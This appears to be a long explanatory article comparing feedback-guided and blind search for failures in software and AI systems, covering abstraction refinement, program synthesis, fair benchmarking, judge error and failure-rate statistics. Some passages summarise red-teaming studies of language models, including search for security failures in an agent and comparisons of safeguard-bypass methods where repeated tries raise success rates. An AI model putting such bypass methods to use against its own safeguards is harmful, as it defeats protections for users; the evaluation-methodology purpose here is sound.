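# Counterexample-guided and undirected search for failures in AI systems

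## What guided and blind search are

Testing an AI system, called the target, means choosing inputs, running the target on them and checking the outputs. A failure is a run that breaks a stated requirement. The judge determines whether a run is a failure, and can be a logical formula, a program, a person or another model. The budget limits the number of runs, or the time or money, that the search can use.

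The number of tests that can be run is nearly always tiny compared with the number of possible inputs. A routine that reads one 32-bit number has more than four billion possible inputs, and a chatbot accepts any text a user types. Single runs can also be slow. In *Approximation-Refinement Testing of Compute-Intensive Cyber-Physical Models*, Menghi, Nejati and colleagues (2019) worked with a computer model of a satellite that took about 84 minutes on average to simulate 24 hours of flight, so a full day of testing allows about 17 runs.

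In blind search, also called undirected search, the tester chooses each test without using the results of earlier tests, while in guided search the tester uses those results to help choose the next one.

### Three degrees of guidance

A tester can put a lot of knowledge into a blind search before the first run. The satellite model, for example, takes four temperature signals as input, and pure random noise would not resemble real temperatures. The company that supplied the model therefore gave each signal a range (−20 to 50 for three of the four) and 16 control points joined by a smooth curve. Random draws then look like temperatures that a satellite might encounter. The search is still blind because the results of earlier runs don't change how later inputs are drawn.

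Score-steered search adds a distance score, which measures how close a passing run came to failing. The satellite's orientation must stay within two degrees of its intended value for the whole simulated day, so the natural score is two minus the largest error in the run. A run with a largest error of 0.5 degrees scores 1.5, a run with a largest error of 1.9 scores 0.1, and any score below zero is a failure. (The formula printed in the paper reverses the subtraction, which would mark safe runs as failures.) A hill-climbing search changes the current input slightly, runs the target again and keeps the change if the score drops, which works without knowing why the satellite drifts.

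At the third degree, the tester keeps a hypothesis about where or how the target fails. Counterexample-guided search is guided search that keeps an explicit hypothesis or model of the target and revises it whenever a test contradicts it. *When does my Program do this?*, by Kampmann, Havrikov and colleagues, describes a tool called Alhazen that works this way. Alhazen starts from inputs with known outcomes, uses a grammar to split them into features, and fits a decision tree that links features to failures. It then uses the grammar to generate new inputs that could strengthen or refute those links, and repeats the cycle. For grep, a standard program for searching text, Alhazen produced a rule that a developer can read: grep fails whenever the user combines the "fixed strings" option with an empty search string.

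The hypothesis can also be a surrogate, a faster, approximate model of the target that the tester searches in its place. Menghi and colleagues fitted a surrogate to a few recorded runs of a slow target model, and refitted it each time it predicted a failure that did not occur in the target. Within that loop, they ran an ordinary score-steered search on the surrogate, so one degree of guidance can be used inside another.

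Only the third degree is counterexample-guided in the strict sense, but many papers also use the phrase for score-steered search, or for any loop in which failures feed back into something. A method that has no hypothesis or model to revise belongs to the second degree at most.

### What a counterexample refutes

A counterexample is a case that refutes a claim, and a search for failures involves two claims. The first is that the target meets its requirement, which a single failure refutes. The second is the tester's hypothesis about which inputs make the target fail. If the tester expects a failure on some input and the target handles it correctly, that pass refutes the hypothesis. A failure that the hypothesis did not predict refutes both claims.

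Research on model learning uses "counterexample" only to mean an input that refutes a hypothesis. *Complementing Model Learning with Mutation-Based Fuzzing* (2016) describes the standard set-up, which has a learner and a teacher. The learner asks what the target outputs for particular input sequences and builds a hypothesis from the answers. It then asks whether the hypothesis is equivalent to the target. If it is not, the teacher returns an input sequence on which the two differ, and the learner repairs the hypothesis. The target may be behaving correctly on that input, because this process doesn't check it against any requirement.

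Black-box checking combines the two senses. *Black Box Checking* (Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis, 1999) proposed it for systems whose internal structure is unknown. The tester learns a model of the target, checks the model against the requirement, and tries any predicted failure on the target. If the target fails as predicted, the tester has found a bug, and if it passes, the tester has found an error in the model. Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) point out that the original proposal runs this check on every intermediate model, while most later applications wait until they can find no more counterexamples to the model. Those applications miss the chance to find bugs early and to use failed predictions to correct the model as it is learned.

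The main reason to expect anything from the third degree of guidance is that a tester with a hypothesis can learn from a pass. If the hypothesis predicted a failure, a pass can be the tester's most informative result, whereas a blind tester learns little from one.

### Abstraction refinement

The phrase "counterexample-guided" comes from formal verification, where engineers try to prove that a design meets its requirement. Their main tool is the model checker, a program that explores every state a design can reach and returns either a proof that the requirement holds or a trace that breaks it. The number of states multiplies with each added variable, and large designs defeat the tool. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*, presented an automatic way round this in 2000:

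1. Build a simplified model by merging states that the conditions in the program and the requirement cannot tell apart.
2. Run the model checker on the simplified model. If the requirement holds there, it holds in the real design, and the work is over.
3. If the checker returns a failing trace, see whether the real design can follow it. If it can, the failure is genuine.
4. If it cannot, the trace is a spurious counterexample: a failure that the simplified model predicts and the real system does not have. Find the first point at which the real design departs from the trace, split the merged state there, and go back to step 2.

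Their example is a traffic light that runs from red to green to yellow and back to red, with the requirement that it must always return to red. A simplified model merges green and yellow into a single state, "go". Because the real light can step from green to yellow, the simplified light can step from "go" to "go", and can repeat that step forever. The checker therefore returns the trace red, go, go, go and so on. This trace is spurious because the real light cannot follow it: yellow leads only to red. Splitting "go" back into green and yellow removes the trace.

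Step 2 is sound because the simplified model keeps a step between two merged states whenever the real design has a step from a member of one to a member of the other. The model can therefore do everything the real design can do, and usually more, so its only mistakes are false alarms. The hard part is deciding how to split the merged states. Clarke and colleagues proved that finding the coarsest split that removes a given false alarm is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case. They instead used a fast method that finds a good enough split. On a Fujitsu chip design with about 500 latches, two versions of the standard checker could not complete the verification, while the new method found a subtle error after three refinements.

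An earlier form of this idea, Robert Kurshan's localization reduction, starts with the few variables closest to the requirement, lets all others take arbitrary values, and adds more variables when a counterexample proves spurious. Clarke and colleagues made the refinements finer, so that a variable could be partly simplified instead of either fully included or left out.

Menghi and colleagues, who name abstraction refinement as their inspiration, use a surrogate to apply the loop to testing. Because they fit the surrogate to data, it can predict failures that the target lacks and miss failures that the target has. A failure confirmed on the target is still a real failure, but finding no failures in the surrogate no longer proves that the target has none.

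### Inductive synthesis

*Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs* (Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues, 2006) uses a similar loop to write programs. The programmer supplies a specification and a program with holes in it. A synthesizer proposes values for the holes that work on a small set of inputs, which starts with a single random input. A verifier then looks for any input on which the completed program breaks the specification. If it finds one, that input joins the set, and the synthesizer proposes new values.

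*Program sketching* (Solar-Lezama, 2012) gives a small example in which the synthesizer must fill the hole in "y = x × ?" so that y always equals x + x. If the first random input is 0, every constant works, so the synthesizer might propose 5. The verifier then returns the input 1, for which the program gives 5 but the specification requires 2. Only 2 fits both inputs, so the synthesizer's second proposal is correct.

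The method rests on Solar-Lezama's empirical hypothesis that a few inputs covering the corner cases are usually enough to determine the whole program. This is often true. For example, the 2006 system needed 655 rounds and about an hour to fill in the lookup tables of a standard cipher, which had 32,768 unknown bits in all. But feedback saves work only when one result gives information about other inputs, and Solar-Lezama also reports a case in which the hypothesis fails. When the program is a blank table of sums for pairs of small numbers, each counterexample determines only one entry, so the loop needs as many rounds as there are inputs.

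He acknowledges a debt to abstraction refinement, where a simplified model stands in for the design just as the small set of inputs stands in for the full set. In *Are There Good Mistakes?*, Jha and Seshia (2014) compare the loop to model learning, where the teacher acts as the verifier, and note that the loop is sure to end with a correct program only if the number of candidate programs is finite. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (Jha and Seshia, 2015) also assumes that every answer from the verifier is correct, which nobody can assume of a human judge or a language model.

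In synthesis, a synthesizer revises a program and relies on a verifier to find failures, whereas a tester revises a hypothesis about an existing program and can contradict it only by running that program, one run at a time. Recent work on language models mostly follows the synthesis pattern. In *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (2026), a model proposes a regular expression (a pattern that describes a set of strings) and revises it when a teacher returns strings that it misclassifies. In *Counterexamples as Feedback for Agent Self-Correction* (2026), an agent repairs its own output in much the same way. Such results concern using counterexamples to improve an answer, which is a different skill from choosing the next test of somebody else's system.

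### A booking assistant, tested twice

A hypothetical example shows the difference between guided and blind search. A hotel's booking assistant accepts requests in English, French, German, Spanish and Italian. It books the wrong dates when the request is in French and the stay crosses the end of a month, and at no other time. The judge is a short program that compares the booked dates with the requested ones. Every stay lasts three nights, and the search is limited to six runs.

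The guided tester starts with a hunch that the system mishandles stays that run from one month into the next. After each result, the tester adopts a simple claim that fits all the results so far. The blind tester picks a language and a date at random each time.

| Test | Guided search | Hypothesis after the test | Blind search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | English, 29 April to 2 May: pass | Month-crossing stays fail in languages other than English | Italian, 3 to 6 February: pass |
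| 2 | French, 29 April to 2 May: failure | Unchanged | English, 17 to 20 August: pass |
| 3 | German, 29 April to 2 May: pass | French requests fail, whatever the dates | French, 8 to 11 May: pass |
| 4 | French, 10 to 13 April: pass | French requests fail if the stay crosses a month's end | Spanish, 30 September to 3 October: pass |
| 5 | French, 29 June to 2 July: failure | Unchanged | German, 21 to 24 November: pass |
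| 6 | French, 28 to 31 July: pass | Unchanged | English, 12 to 15 June: pass |

The failure in test 2 refutes the claim that the assistant works, and the passes in tests 1, 3 and 4 refute the tester's successive hypotheses. Tests 3 and 4 reveal the most about the cause because each changes one thing about a request that failed. *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing*, a paper from 2000, describes a systematic way to do this. It treats a failing scenario as a working one plus a list of changes, tests scenarios with only some of those changes, and allows "unresolved" as a third outcome beside pass and failure. Test 6 checks that late dates alone don't cause a failure. The final rule is correct, but the tests don't fully establish it because the tester never tried Spanish or Italian.

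The blind tester found nothing, which was the likely result. About one random request in fifty is both French and month-crossing, so six requests had roughly an 11% chance of including a failure. Tests 3 and 4 of the blind search each met half of the condition, but this judge returns only right or wrong, so their results look the same as any other pass and a distance score would not have helped.

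Feedback explains only part of the gap, however. The guided tester also started with a good hunch about month ends and was lucky to try French second. A blind tester with the same hunch, who tested only month-crossing stays in randomly chosen languages, would have a 74% chance of finding at least one failure in six tests. A fixed checklist that tested one such stay in each of the five languages would always find a failure by its fifth test, without using any earlier results. In this example, feedback helps little with finding the first failure but a good deal with working out its extent.

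To measure how much feedback contributes, an experimenter needs a no-feedback control, which is the same test generator run on the same budget with its feedback switched off. For the booking assistant, the fair control is the blind tester who shares the hunch (74%). An experimenter who instead used the tester who draws from all requests (11%) would wrongly credit feedback with the benefit of the hunch.

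## How to compare two search methods fairly

The booking-assistant example showed how much the choice of baseline matters. A result can depend just as much on what counts as one success, how the budget is measured and what errors the judge makes.

### Units of success

"Finds more failures" can mean reaching the first failure sooner, producing more failing runs, uncovering more kinds of failure, or uncovering the failures that do most harm. These can give opposite answers. Suppose five separate regions of the input space each hold 1% of all inputs, and the target fails on every input in these regions and nowhere else. Two searches each have 200 runs. The blind search draws inputs uniformly. The guided search does the same until its first failure, and then spends the rest of its budget on close neighbours of that input, all in the same region. If only one of the five kinds of failure does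 serious harm, the average results are:

| Unit | Blind search | Guided search |
|---|---|---|
| Runs up to the first failure | 20 | 20 |
| Failing runs | 10 | about 180 |
| Kinds of failure found, out of five | 4.3 | 1 |
| Chance of finding the harmful kind | 87% | 20% |

Both searches take equally long to find their first failure, because the guided search has nothing to learn from until then. After that, the guided search finds 18 times as many failing runs but only a quarter as many kinds of failure. A better guided search would leave a region after a few failures, but it would score lower if the experimenter counted failing runs.

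The same trade-off appears in real experiments. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) compared random testing with five fuzzers, programs that run a target on large numbers of automatically generated or altered inputs. The targets were learned controllers for a car in a valley, a two-legged robot and a simulated self-driving car. MDPFuzz caused the most crashes, but SeqDivFuzz, which cuts short any run that resembles earlier ones, caused more varied crashes. When the controllers were retrained on the crashes, the methods designed for variety improved them most, so variety seems to matter more than the number of crashes, at least for repair.

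In *Large Empirical Case Study* (2026), Bhatt, Wood and colleagues looked for security failures in an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They adapted Go-Explore, an algorithm that keeps an archive of the states it has reached and returns to them to explore further. One elaborate searcher found five confirmed failures in 180 seconds, all of the same type. Three simpler searchers sharing the same 180 seconds found two confirmed failures, each of a different type. They also ran growing numbers of simple searchers. The number of failure types stopped rising at four, with about 20 searchers, while the number of confirmed failures rose to 54 with 100 searchers.

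To count kinds of failure, an experimenter needs a rule for deciding when two failures are the same kind. Studies of ordinary software often group crashes by the last few function calls before the crash. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) found in its experiments that such rules can greatly over-count bugs, and can also hide bugs by grouping different ones together. *My Fuzzer Beats Them All!* (2021) explains that two bugs can crash through the same calls, and that one bug can crash through different calls. It recommends counting bugs in programs whose bugs the experimenter already knows. Wrong answers from a language model leave no such record of calls, so a person or another model has to group them, preferably without being told which search produced which failure.

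No single measure suits every purpose. *UNIFUZZ* (2020) proposes six groups of measures: the number of unique bugs, their quality, the speed of finding them, stability across repeated runs, code coverage, and overhead. Experimenters should choose their measures, including any weights for harm, before they see the results.

### Baselines

Uniform sampling gives every possible input the same chance of being chosen. If a guided method beats it, the method as a whole has some value, but the advantage may come from the tester's knowledge, the input generator or the feedback. Kang and colleagues note that papers on new fuzzers frequently leave out a comparison with random testing, and they found in their own experiments that random testing did better than many of the proposed methods, particularly on simple tasks.

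Sampling from natural use draws inputs in the same proportions as users send them, so it estimates how often users encounter a failure. A search method that outperforms this sampling finds problems sooner than ordinary use would.

Comparing a search method with a replay of a fixed test set measures what new tests add to the ones a team already has. A good fixed set can be hard to beat. The five-language checklist, for example, would always have found the booking assistant's bug. But if a search method does beat a fixed set, the reason may only be that its tests are better written.

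Only the no-feedback control isolates the effect of feedback, because any difference from it beyond chance must come from the results of earlier tests. When a language model writes the tests, deleting the whole history removes both the results and the list of earlier tests, which the model could use to avoid repeats. A stricter control shows the model its earlier tests and hides only their results.

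In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) ran a similar control in the neighbouring field of code evolution, where a language model searches for good programs by rewriting earlier ones that scored well. Their control asked a model for each program independently and kept the best. It matched or beat ShinkaEvolve, an elaborate evolutionary system, on four of nine mathematical problems, at $20 per problem. A second baseline, which showed the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run without error, matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six.

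The comparison was not fully controlled, because ShinkaEvolve mixed a strong model with two cheaper ones while the baselines used only the strong one, and ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem. In ten machine-learning competitions, independent sampling matched or beat a specialised evolutionary system on only two, while the second baseline did so on six. Some feedback apparently did help in these competitions, but the evolutionary system's elaborate methods for using it added little.

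Gideoni and colleagues also measured how much expert hints can contribute to a search. ShinkaEvolve reached its best previously reported result on a circle-packing problem in all three runs when its instructions included such hints, but in only one of three runs when the instructions were minimal. Both methods in a comparison therefore need the same instructions.

The Go-Explore study uses weak baselines. One table compares Go-Explore's measured results with those of manual testing, listed as finding one or two real attacks, and random fuzzing, listed as finding none. The table labels the figures for these two methods as typical ranges from the literature, "not run by us". The study did not run random fuzzing on the same agent with the same tools for the same length of time, so the zero is not evidence that Go-Explore beats it. All 28 of the study's main runs use some version of Go-Explore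 with its feedback switched on.

### Variation between runs

Most searches make some choices at random, so the same method can do well in one run and badly in another. The random seed, the number that starts a program's random-number generator, determines those choices. Bhatt and colleagues ran two versions of their searcher with five seeds each. The versions differ in how they decide whether two states are the same. The simpler version raised 2, 0, 1, 3 and 3 alarms, and the more detailed version raised 16, 0, 1, 4 and 2.

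The averages are 1.8 and 4.6, but the detailed version's apparent advantage comes entirely from the seed that gave 16. Without that seed, both versions average exactly 1.75. Most of the study's other experiments also use that seed, including the one that found that extra rewards for progress cut the number of alarms from 16 to 1. Without those rewards, the other four seeds gave between 0 and 4 alarms. Bhatt and colleagues accept that their single-seed results are uncertain, and in their set-up the averages settled after three or four seeds.

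Research on fuzzing has stricter conventions. *My Fuzzer Beats Them All!* cites a recommendation to run 30 trials of 24 hours each and compare the results with the Mann–Whitney test. This test ranks the runs of both methods together and checks whether one method ranks higher than chance would explain, without assuming a particular distribution. The recommendation also includes measuring the size of the difference as the probability that a random run of one method beats a random run of the other. None of the studies that paper lists used 30 trials. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* reviewed 32 papers and found none that fully followed sound practice, which it defines as including a baseline under the same conditions and repeated trials with statistical tests.

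### Budgets

Giving both methods the same number of target runs is fair when running the target takes most of the time or money, as with the slow satellite model. In other cases, judging the results or choosing the tests takes more. Suppose a chatbot's answer costs one cent, judging it costs another cent, and a guided search that rereads its whole history spends eight more cents choosing each test. For $100, a blind search gets 5,000 tests and the guided search gets 1,000, so the guided search must find five times as many failures per test to match the blind search's total. The guided search's budget should also include any runs used to tune it or fit its surrogate.

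Comparing methods at equal cost can also give a different result from comparing them at equal time. Undirected tests can all run at once, whereas a guided search has to wait for results before it chooses again. At the same budget of $20 per problem, Gideoni and colleagues' two simple baselines finished in one to three hours, and ShinkaEvolve took about ten.

A less visible difference is the number of tries each method gets per item. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a published comparison of two ways of getting round a model's safeguards, which reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The experimenters gave the method with the higher rate 392 tries at each request and counted the best result, but gave the other method only one try. A method that works on 1% of tries has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392, so the two percentages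 measure different things.

Chouldechova and colleagues also tested plain repetition as a baseline. With 50 tries per request, it succeeded on 83% of requests, close to the 88% an earlier study reported for the best of 17 elaborate methods on the same model. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable. However, the plain baseline in the earlier study got only one try.

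### Errors of the judge

Both searches must be judged by the same test for failure, and even an obscure setting can make the test differ. Haq and colleagues reported in 2023 that the guided search MORLOT beat random testing on a simulated self-driving car. MORLOT changes the traffic, pedestrians and weather around the car, and learns which changes bring it closer to breaking a requirement. Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) and found a setting that controls how the software detects collisions.

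By default, random testing counted a collision only if the measured distance between two objects fell to zero. In most collisions that the simulator's sensors registered, the distance stopped just above zero, and only MORLOT's code corrected for this. On a straight road, MORLOT found an average of 6.15 violations per run and random testing found 1.70. With the sensors switched on, random testing found 6.20. Over 20 repetitions on each of three routes, the two methods no longer differed significantly in how many requirements they broke, so MORLOT's earlier lead came from the difference in how collisions were counted. Giamattei and colleagues then redesigned the learner with a single goal and more detailed information about its surroundings, and this version did beat random testing.

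A judge that applies the same rules to two search methods can still favour one of them. Let f be the true failure rate, h the share of real failures that the judge catches, and a the share of passes that it wrongly flags. The measured failure rate is then, on average, h·f + a·(1 − f). In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both fail half the time and the judge classifies 80% of each system's outputs correctly. Yet the measured rates are 60% and 46% if h and a are 90% and 30% for one system and 76% and 16% for the other. The judge's h and a can also differ between two search methods, because the methods draw different kinds of output from the target.

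False alarms do the most damage when failures are rare. Suppose the target fails on 0.1% of inputs, and the judge catches every failure but also flags 2% of the runs that pass. In 10,000 blind tests, the judge will flag about 10 real failures and 200 false alarms, so about 95% of its flags will be wrong.

A 2% rate of false alarms is realistic. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) applied eight automatic judges to the same 1,040 responses from two language models, of which a human annotator had marked 48 as failures. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, missed 3 of the 48 and wrongly flagged 20 of the other 992, or 2.0%. The human labels gave failure rates of 4.2% and 5.0% for the two models, but the judges' figures ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, and judges disagreed about which model was weaker. The rate also depended on the cutoff. One judge scored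 responses from 1 to 5, and its failure rate was 4.6% when scores of 3 and above counted as failures but 1.3% when only 5 did. The human labels came from a single annotator, so they may contain errors too.

Guided search can make the problem of false alarms worse. An undirected search finds false alarms at the rate they normally occur, while a guided search treats each alarm as a success and looks for similar cases. In the Go-Explore study, 70–90% of alarms were false. A version with added rewards for alarms and signs of progress raised 18 alarms but found no confirmed attacks, in a test on only one seed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that model judges become unreliable on the unusual outputs that adversarial search produces.

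Judging the flagged runs again helps only if the errors are independent, in which case a second judgement with the same error rate would cut the 200 false alarms to about 4. But judges often repeat their mistakes. One judge in the comparison by Wan and colleagues flagged refusals because they mentioned weapons, and would presumably flag them again. A person or a different kind of judge has to check such cases. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) adds that commercial models used as judges may change over time, so two methods tested months apart may have been scored by different judges.

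Some apparent failures are caused by the test. A search that can alter a road or terrain may create a situation that no driver or robot could handle. Kang and colleagues therefore count a crash only if a second, independently trained controller completes the same task. This rule is cautious, since it also discards real failures that both controllers share.

### Selection by luck

A search that selects the worst results will include some that are bad only by chance, even if the judge makes no errors. Suppose a target handles 200 categories of input and fails on 10% of the inputs in each, and a tester runs 10 tests per category. Each category has a 1.3% chance of showing four or more failures. On average, two or three of the 200 will show a failure rate of 40% or more by chance, and the tester has a 92% chance of seeing at least one. Searches for failing categories are prone to this error because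 they select for bad results, as are searches that give extra trials to inputs that did badly early on.

The results that led a search to select a category can overstate how often it fails, so the failure rate should be estimated from fresh tests alone. If a category failed 40% of the earlier tests but its true failure rate is 10%, it would fail about 5 of 50 fresh tests instead of 20. Both methods in a comparison need this re-testing, and the fresh tests should count toward each method's budget.

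Gideoni and colleagues observed the effect when they searched for programs that combine several language-model calls to answer competition mathematics questions. They scored each candidate on only three passes over a small set of questions. On a new set, the programs selected by the automated searches lost more than 10% in accuracy, while a simple hand-designed majority vote lost about 5%. The new questions were probably harder, but this does not explain the whole drop, because the selected programs' scores also fell when the researchers ran them ten times on the original questions. The researchers then re-tested only the top candidates more thoroughly and found a program that held up on the new set. They estimate that re-testing the top 20% costs half as much as testing every candidate that thoroughly.

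### From failures to failure rates

The guided tester found two failures in six runs of the booking assistant (33%), although only about 2% of random requests fail. A guided search chooses tests to find failures, so its failure rate depends on the choice of tests as well as the quality of the system being tested.

Reweighting can correct a failure rate inflated by targeted testing if the tester knows how likely each test was to be chosen. Suppose French requests with dates that cross into a new month make up 2% of natural use, and a tester devotes 50 of 100 tests to them. Those 50 all fail, and the other 50 pass. Each result should be weighted by its type's share of natural use divided by its share of the tests. Each failure then has a weight of 0.02/0.5, or 0.04, and the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.04/100, or 2%, instead of the unweighted 50%.

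*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) notes that ecologists use the Horvitz–Thompson estimator to correct surveys that adapt to what they have already found, and calls for similar corrections in guided software testing. The estimator needs a known probability for every choice and some chance of testing every input that occurs in use. Searches guided by human hunches or hill climbing rarely meet these conditions. The simplest alternative is to set aside part of the budget for a separate random sample of inputs from natural use.

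Adaptive choices also distort estimates of what remains to be found. *STADS* (2018) treats testing as a search for new species and estimates the chance that the next test will reveal one. Its estimates assume that the chance of hitting each species stays roughly constant, but a guided search changes those chances. The distortion was large at the start of a campaign and shrank as discoveries slowed. A tester with a few dozen runs is probably still in that early phase.

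Instead of estimating the overall failure rate, a tester can ask whether the system has any failure mode, which adaptive tests can answer. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) defines a failure mode as a sizeable subgroup of inputs (at least 5% of the total in its experiments) on which average performance falls below a threshold. The tester bets against the claim that the system has no failure mode, one test at a time, and may use every earlier result to choose the next subgroup.

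Suppose the threshold is 80% correct and the tester bets that the chosen subgroup is only 60% correct. The tester starts with a stake of 1. Each wrong answer multiplies the stake by 0.4/0.2 = 2, and each right answer multiplies it by 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. If the subgroup is exactly 80% correct, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 1, so the tester makes no profit on average. If the subgroup does better, the tester loses on average. This holds whichever subgroup comes next. When the system has no failure mode, the stake therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. A tester whose stake reaches 20 can reject the claim at the usual 5% level. Six wrong answers and four right ones, for example, bring the stake to 20.25.

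The tester can stop at any time without losing this guarantee, whereas someone who keeps checking an ordinary significance test will eventually get a positive result even if nothing is wrong. However, the tester must choose a subgroup and then draw a case from it at random, because picking individual cases by hand would invalidate the calculation. Rejecting the claim shows only that some failure mode exists, not how bad it is. The test also relies on the judge's scores, so errors in those scores affect the result.

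Zhou and colleagues improved on the fixed bet by letting the predicted accuracy follow the results so far, and by spreading the stake over many possible starting points, since a tester may need time to find a weak subgroup. They tried the methods on science questions, using a system they had made worse at chemistry. Guided testing detected the weakness far more often than plans fixed in advance, and a tester who already knew where to look needed only 15 to 25 cases. They also tried the methods on a language-model system that extracts social information from clinical notes. Its accuracy was 88% overall but ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. Their automated guided tester was not told the categories, but it learned to concentrate on the weak ones.

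A failed search is harder to interpret. Zhou and colleagues treat it as a test of a second claim, that the tester will settle on subgroups below the threshold within a set number of runs. Rejecting this claim means the system has passed this particular audit. They prove that no valid test can usefully reject the claim before the set number of runs is over, and that a pass implies general robustness only if the tester's strategy would eventually find any failure mode that exists. In their experiments, audits that followed a plan fixed in advance often passed the system with the chemistry weakness. Those passes were statistically correct, because the audits had failed to find the weakness, but a reader could easily mistake them for evidence that the system was robust.

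## What mathematics says about when feedback helps

### The price of blind search

Suppose a blind search draws its tests independently, and each test has the same probability p of failing. All n tests pass with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The first failure takes 1/p tests on average, or 1,000 tests if the target fails on one input in a thousand. But half of such searches will find a failure within 693 tests, while a 95% chance of finding one requires about 3,000.

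The same formula bounds the failure rate when no test fails. Chen, Tse and Yu (2001) explain in *Proportional sampling strategy*, a review of research on how to select tests, that if n random tests all pass, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For 3,000 tests, this bound is about 0.1%.

### A break-even rule

Guided tests usually cost more than blind ones, because somebody or something has to study the earlier results. Suppose each guided test costs as much as c blind tests. The search needs m tests to learn something useful, and after that each test fails with probability q. Its average cost up to the first failure is c(m + 1/q) blind tests, so it beats blind search when

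c(m + 1/q) < 1/p.

With c = 5, m = 50 and q = 0.02, the guided search takes 5 × (50 + 50) = 500 units of effort. Blind search takes 1,000 units if the target fails on 0.1% of random inputs, 500 if it fails on 0.2%, and 100 if it fails on 1%, so the guided search takes less effort only when the failure rate is below 0.2%. A better hypothesis would not change the result at 1%, because the guided search would still take 255 units even if the hypothesis were always right (q = 1). Feedback that takes a lot of effort to get is therefore worth using only when failures are rare.

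The rule leaves out the chance that the learning phase itself finds a failure. If the 50 learning tests fail as often as blind ones, the guided search needs about 480 tests when p is 0.1% and about 350 when it is 1%. Neither figure changes which search needs fewer tests.

A more serious assumption is that the learning works. Suppose p is 0.1% and the tester sometimes forms a useless hypothesis, so that later tests fail no more often than blind ones but still take five times as much effort. With a useless hypothesis, the search takes as much effort as 5 × (50 + 1,000) = 5,250 blind tests, so the tester needs a useful one about 90% of the time to beat blind search on average. A tester who recognised a useless hypothesis immediately and went back to blind search would use only the effort of 250 + 1,000 = 1,250 blind tests, and would need a useful hypothesis only a third of the time. Recognising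 a useless hypothesis takes some tests in practice, so the true requirement lies between these figures.

The guided search has to learn only once, even if the tester wants several failing runs. To find k failures, it takes as much effort as c(m + k/q) blind runs, while the blind search takes k/p runs. If p is 1% and q is 10%, the guided search takes the equivalent of 300 blind runs to find its first failure and the blind search takes 100, but the two are level at the fifth failure, and the guided search takes less effort after that. If q is smaller than c times p, the guided search never catches up. This calculation counts failing runs, which may all be of the same kind.

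### Random and systematic software testing

Böhme and Paul (2015), in *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, compared fast and slow tests more fully. They divide a program's inputs into groups, where the inputs in each group either all reveal the same error or all reveal none. They assume that the number of inputs is finite, that the same input always gives the same result, and that the tester doesn't know in advance which groups contain errors. A random tester takes one unit of time per test and may test the same group many times. A systematic tester analyses the program, takes c units of time per test, and tests each group exactly once in random order. This systematic tester is an ideal, since no real tool can identify the groups perfectly.

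In one of their examples, a program has 1,000 groups of equal size, 15 of which contain an error, and a systematic test takes twice as long as a random one. After 800 units of time, the systematic tester has found 6 errors on average and the random tester about 8. After 1,600 units, each has found 12. The random tester slows down because more and more of its tests land in groups it has already tested, while the systematic tester continues at the same pace and finishes all the groups after 2,000 units.

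Böhme and Paul then calculated how long a systematic test can take before random testing becomes the better choice. If the goal is to cover groups that together contain a share x of all inputs, a systematic test can take at most about 1/(ex(1 − x)) times as long as a random one, where e is about 2.718. For 90% of inputs the limit is 4.1, so if a random test takes 10 milliseconds, a systematic test must take less than 41. This upper bound applies to all programs, but the limit for a particular program can be much lower. For example, it is about 2.6 when the groups are equal in size.

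When the goal is to find as many errors as possible in a fixed time, the sizes of the groups matter more. A random test is less likely to hit a small group than a large one, while the systematic tester is equally likely to pick any untested group. If a systematic test takes c times as long as a random one, the systematic tester is ahead from the start when the groups with errors are, on average, less than 1/c the size of a typical group. In Böhme and Paul's simulations, systematic testing could take much longer per test and still find more errors when a program had a few huge groups and many tiny ones.

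They also propose a hybrid that starts with random tests and switches to systematic ones when the expected wait for a new group exceeds c. With equal groups and c = 2, it switches once random tests have covered half of them. In the simulations, the hybrid roughly matched the better of the two methods or beat both. The systematic tester keeps track of which groups it has tested but ignores whether the tests passed, so it isn't guided in the sense used here. But the same reasoning applies to guided search, where a tester should find the common failures with quick random tests before running slower ones.

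### Dividing the inputs into groups

In practice, testers group inputs by a rule of thumb, such as which feature of the program each input uses, and hope that the inputs in each group behave alike. In 1984, Duran and Ntafos ran simulations in which this method, called partition testing, did only slightly better than random testing, which surprised many researchers.

Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, repeated these simulations with different settings. They assumed that the groups of inputs don't overlap, that partition testing picks inputs at random within each group, and that it runs the same number of tests as random testing. In the basic set-up, each of 25 groups gets one test. The program fails on almost every input in a few groups and on less than 5% of inputs in the rest. Random testing was always at least 80% as effective as partition testing,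 even when they changed the number of bad groups, the failure rates or the number of tests. Making the inputs within each group behave more alike hardly helped partition testing.

The gap between partition testing and random testing widened when Hamlet and Taylor made random inputs less likely to land in groups with high failure rates. In one such setting, partition testing found a failure 71% of the time and random testing 48%. Hamlet and Taylor concluded that partition testing has an advantage only when it puts more tests where failures can occur.

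A small example shows the effect. Suppose a target fails on 20% of the inputs in one half of its input space and never in the other half, and the tester has 10 tests:

| Allocation of the 10 tests | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| At random over the whole space | 65% |
| 5 in each half | 67% |
| 9 in the failing half, 1 in the other | 87% |
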